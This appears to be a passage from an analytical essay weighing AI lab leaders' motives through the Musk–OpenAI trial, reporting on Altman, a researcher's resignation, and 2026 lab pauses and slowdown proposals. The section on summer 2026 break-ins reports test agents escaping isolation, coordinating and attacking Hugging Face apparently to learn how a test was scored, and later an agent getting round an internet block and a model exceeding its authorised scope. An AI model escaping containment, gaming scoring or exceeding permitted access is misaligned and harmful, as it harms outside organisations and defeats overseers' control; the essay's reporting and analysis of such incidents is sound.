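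These first-hand admissions show that money was one of his motives. His notes also give a partial answer to whether he would have worked on AGI without it. In November 2017 he ranked his options. His first choice was a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, his second was a well-funded non-profit, and his third was to leave with Sutskever and start something of their own. A non-profit was very unlikely to make him a billionaire, yet he preferred it to leaving, which suggests he would have accepted the work without the fortune, at least in 2017.

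OpenAI published that ranking itself in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which puts extracts from Musk's court filing beside longer passages from the same notes. The comparison shows how selective quotation can mislead. The filing quotes Brockman's remark that it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. The longer passage shows that he thought he shouldn't do this. He also wrote that the founders couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) Musk's lawyers presented this as concealment, but Brockman may equally have been telling himself not to make a false promise.

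In another line, which looks no better in context, Brockman predicted that Musk would accuse the founders of not having been "honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company, and that Musk would be right. OpenAI replies that nobody lied to Musk and that the founders never accepted his terms. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that November that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. OpenAI's extracts are selective too, and the longer passage has a marked omission.

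Misleading a donor about a company's legal form affects how much weight the same people's promises about safety deserve, but it is very different from wanting to endanger anybody.

Notes from a September 2017 call bear more directly on singularitarian belief. Sutskever suggested that OpenAI's mission could be to minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI". This is almost exactly Yudkowsky's old vocabulary, used in a private conversation where Musk was the only person Sutskever might have wanted to impress. The remark supports Gebru and Torres's claim that the movement's ideas shaped the company, and it counts against the theory that the founders invented those ideas for investors. Sutskever had absorbed the idea of preventing a catastrophe by building the technology first. Musk focused more on persuasion, saying it was "absolutely vital" to tell the story well and keep the moral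 high ground.

Brockman also asked in his notes, after a conversation on the subject, why Musk wouldn't risk his own fortune on OpenAI if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything. Musk could have answered that he expected OpenAI to fail. Before leaving its board in February 2018, he told the founders that it was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google".

### The wish for control

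The founders' quarrel points to a motive besides ideology and money, which is fear of one person controlling AGI. In a letter to Musk during the 2017 negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever acknowledged his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind "could create an AGI dictatorship". They shared the fear, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the phrase, and readers of the LessWrong compilation quote more of the letter. OpenAI also says that Musk demanded majority ownership and full control, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI is his opponent in court, and its post quotes no record of the conversation about his children.

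Wanting to control AGI is almost the opposite of successionism, since it requires the machine to obey a person rather than replace humanity. But the desire for control can be just as dangerous in a race, because the founders' fears of dictatorship make them resemble the players in the race models who would rather risk a disaster than come second.

Brockman and Sutskever also wrote to Altman to ask about his motives. They said they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They were his closest colleagues and could question him whenever they liked, but they still couldn't tell what motivated him. An outsider working from interviews and blog posts should be even less confident.

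The trial did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the verdict was advisory, that the judge agreed with it, and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as a finding about anyone's honesty. Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. He had not yet filed a notice of appeal, according to a Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq written some time after 10 August. By then the court had appointed a mediator, and the parties were still disputing claims about competition.

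### What Altman wants

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (title and length from Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). They interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman, and Altman himself many times. Farrow and Marantz discussed their findings in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

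Marantz said he and Farrow had found many smaller episodes, rather than a single decisive one, behind the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. These episodes led people such as Sutskever to conclude that Altman shouldn't be in charge of such a technology. Farrow said most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Some alleged that he had deceived board members and executives about the safety tests a product needed. Farrow was less severe than the harshest critics. He described Altman as a people-pleaser who "very often wants what you want in this moment", and didn't think he was especially Machiavellian.

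If that is right, it weakens nearly every argument about motive that rests on Altman's words. Marantz said Altman recruited frightened scientists by telling them he was as scared as they were, and that he promises cures for cancer in his more recent blog posts. Critics who think he wants a posthuman future and defenders who think he wants safety can each find sincere-sounding statements to support their view. A remark is better evidence when the audience would probably dislike it. Few readers of a general magazine want to have their brains uploaded, so his comment in 2016 that he would love it may be better evidence of what he wants than his warnings to people who already shared the fear.

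Farrow said that, according to critics within OpenAI, its leaders once considered selling AGI to the highest international bidder and setting China, Russia and the United States against one another. Some safety-minded staff threatened to leave. OpenAI, which never carried out such a plan, disputes the allegation and says this was one of many ideas that people discussed for a time. Marantz said one defence was that they had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it. If the critics' version is accurate, it comes closer to deliberate danger than anything else in these records, because the leaders would have used rivalry between nuclear powers to raise the price. Even then, their aim would have been money or influence, and nobody in the story wants machines to take over.

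Altman's conduct towards governments has several possible explanations. He urged the Biden administration to regulate AI more strictly, then backed the Trump administration's drive to build it faster. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the military use of Anthropic's models, he publicly supported Anthropic's limits while negotiating for the same contract, according to Marantz. A desire for profit or a fear of losing to a rival could explain either action. Altman says he changed as circumstances changed. Farrow called him, in effect, an opponent of regulation. That description was out of date by 9 September 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules.

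Some of the hostile testimony needs discounting. Farrow said rivals had energetically spread allegations about Altman's private life, but the reporters found no evidence for them after months of checking. He thought these stories distracted from the better-supported complaints about Altman's honesty.

### Jacob Coxon's account of his colleagues

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the main training stage of large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public post that drew well over 100 million views. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

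Coxon's account is evidence against the view that talk of AI risk is purely promotional. People who exaggerate the danger to make their product sound powerful should be calmer in private than in public, and he described the reverse. His colleagues don't sound like successionists either, since they are afraid of the outcome. But he didn't name them, and as a researcher on model training he may hear little of what chief executives tell one another.

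Evan Hubinger's public agreement makes the account more credible, because he leads alignment research at Anthropic and was speaking for himself. Axios also reports that he thinks Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Telling investors that the company has no plan for its central problem would probably not raise the share price, which weakens the suspicion of fear marketing. Many people had that suspicion because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion.

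Coxon's finances are also evidence against a publicity stunt. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, whereas a promoter would have waited for them. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that his colleagues are sincere or that the danger is as great as he thinks.

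The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure, not fake. He gave the ordinary explanation for why researchers who see the hazards continue, which is that they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This closely fits fear of rivals, but it also fits recklessness unless their excuse is a good one.

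In the same week, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. He saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He said he was joining to reduce that risk.

The computer scientist Cal Newport judged the same statements more harshly, treating them as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. A warning becomes something like a threat if the person giving it controls the danger and intends to keep creating it. Hubinger works on preventing the outcome, so "threat" fits the company's decision to keep building AI more than it fits his statements.

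### The break-ins of summer 2026

Newport is referring to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well groups of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test was scored.

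The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

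Neither company gained from the break-ins, and OpenAI evidently didn't know about its own until they were over. That rules out knowledge in the Model Penal Code's sense and makes purpose very unlikely, which leaves recklessness or negligence. Newport calls the experiments "reckless" and the behaviour "negligent", but the public accounts don't show whether the people who set up the tests had considered that the agents might escape.

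The companies did deliberately allow some of the danger. Newport complains that OpenAI took a fairly common technology, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. OpenAI can answer that such a test has to work this way, since testers can't learn from a model that refuses to hack what it could do for a criminal who had disabled its refusals. One of Newport's readers similarly argued that competitors and hostile states would try these configurations whether or not the companies did. OpenAI's answer justifies creating the capability in a test, but not using a test environment that the agents could leave.

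Newport thinks OpenAI was desperate for progress on a hacking test because it saw the test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares the experiment to putting a fleet of unproven self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one finishes. He concedes that OpenAI might also have wanted a good score before selling shares to the public, but says people connected to the companies have persuaded him that futurist ideas drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He doesn't name these people, so others can't assess their evidence.

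Anthropic's similar failures are consistent with Newport's theory, because its staff hold similar beliefs, but they are equally consistent with haste in a crowded market. The same reader claimed that models from Meta and the Chinese company behind Kimi had also escaped from tests. That would suggest a cause that isn't limited to two companies with unusually strong Singularitarian beliefs, although Meta is pursuing superintelligence too. It would help to know whether the companies were as careless with routine products as they were in tests that they saw as steps towards superintelligence. If so, ordinary haste would be the better explanation. Under either explanation, the people Newport describes neglected a danger while pursuing another goal.

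### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies' reactions are more informative than the accidents, because the companies give something up by holding back. The table draws on statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters' report of the shelved model, and ETV Bharat's report of remarks by Mark Zuckerberg.

| Company | What it held back in 2026 | Reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (August) | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August |
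| Anthropic (August) | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Improving alignment and security | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI (September) | All other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | An agent in training got round a block on internet access | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI (September) | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new date reported |
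| Meta (disclosed in September) | A model in its Muse series | Safety and security | Not stated |

Sceptics can question OpenAI's caution on several grounds. Its first pause followed an attack on another company, and such attacks invite lawsuits and bad publicity, so a firm that cared only about profit might have paused too. The pause was also short. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of danger in cybersecurity, and two days later it began to release the model. OpenAI's defenders can reply that it limited access at first and that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also has a commercial explanation, because an unreliable agent is hard to sell.

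The September pause is harder to explain by profit, because it covered most of the work on OpenAI's best models and had no fixed end. OpenAI's own report dated the trigger to 20 September, but the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Fear of regulators may therefore have played a part, as well as fear of the models.

These pauses also count against the claim that rivalry leaves the companies no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic each held work back without waiting for a joint agreement, which a developer who raced only because others did would not have done. That supports Geoffrey Irving's view that the companies could stop on their own, but only for pauses of weeks. A company with a lead of a few months can give up two weeks without losing first place.

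The pauses are weaker evidence about succession. A patient successionist would also delay a model that ignored its limits, because it might be a poor successor to humanity. But they do make it less likely that anyone in charge wants superintelligence as soon as possible, whatever it does.

Altman made another concession on 12 September. Fortune reported that he confirmed OpenAI would not go public that year and called the moment "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. If he was sincere, he gave up a chance for early investors to sell their shares. But the same concerns might also have lowered the share price, so waiting may simply have made financial sense.

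Anthropic has also loosened its safety policy, which until February 2026 promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's February report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics can argue that the company removed the commitment just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter. Defenders can respond that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will take the lead.

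Fear of rivals best explains the revision, because Anthropic made its conditions for stopping depend on its competitors' position, though a profit motive would produce much the same clause. A wish for AI to succeed humanity explains it less well, since someone with that wish would have no reason to keep a promise to pause when ahead. In August Anthropic paused training on its riskier environments for several weeks, which suggests that its leaders will accept a small setback even without an unconditional promise to pause. The old policy could have required a much more extensive pause.

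### Offers to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that amounts to a conditional offer. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Employees made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

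Amodei offered to take the easier step unconditionally and made the harder one depend on others. He might have done this because he feared his rivals, or because he wanted credit for restraint without giving anything up. His choice of first step slightly favours the more generous reading, because rivals would need evaluators inside each company to check that a slowdown was real. A company that only wanted credit could have picked something less intrusive.

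Profit could also explain the companies' positions. A joint slowdown protects whoever is ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. Zuckerberg, whose company was trying to catch up, implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model as evidence that companies could manage the risk themselves. This fits self-interest, but Musk agreed with Amodei even though his company was also behind. Zuckerberg may simply think the danger is smaller. A developer who honestly doubts the risk would see no need for a collective pause but would still delay a product with a clear fault, as Meta says it did.

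The replies fit fear of rivals better than a wish for succession, though not by a wide margin. Suppose, for illustration, that one leader in ten is a successionist, that eight in ten leaders who race out of fear would publicly back a slowdown, and that three in ten successionists would do so to avoid suspicion or to get a better heir. Backing Amodei would then lower the chance that a given leader is a successionist from 10% to 4%. An endorsement that commits the leader to nothing should lower the chance less.

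Musk's three words are the clearest case, because they did not commit his company to accepting evaluators or any delay. Twenty-three days later he described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". He may want the transition to go slowly so that people can come along, as he told Dwarkesh Patel in February, or he may have enjoyed agreeing with a competitor who proposed slowing down. Altman's promise is easier to test, because anyone will be able to see whether evaluators arrive at OpenAI, what they may look at, and whether the company lets them publish a finding that would delay a release.
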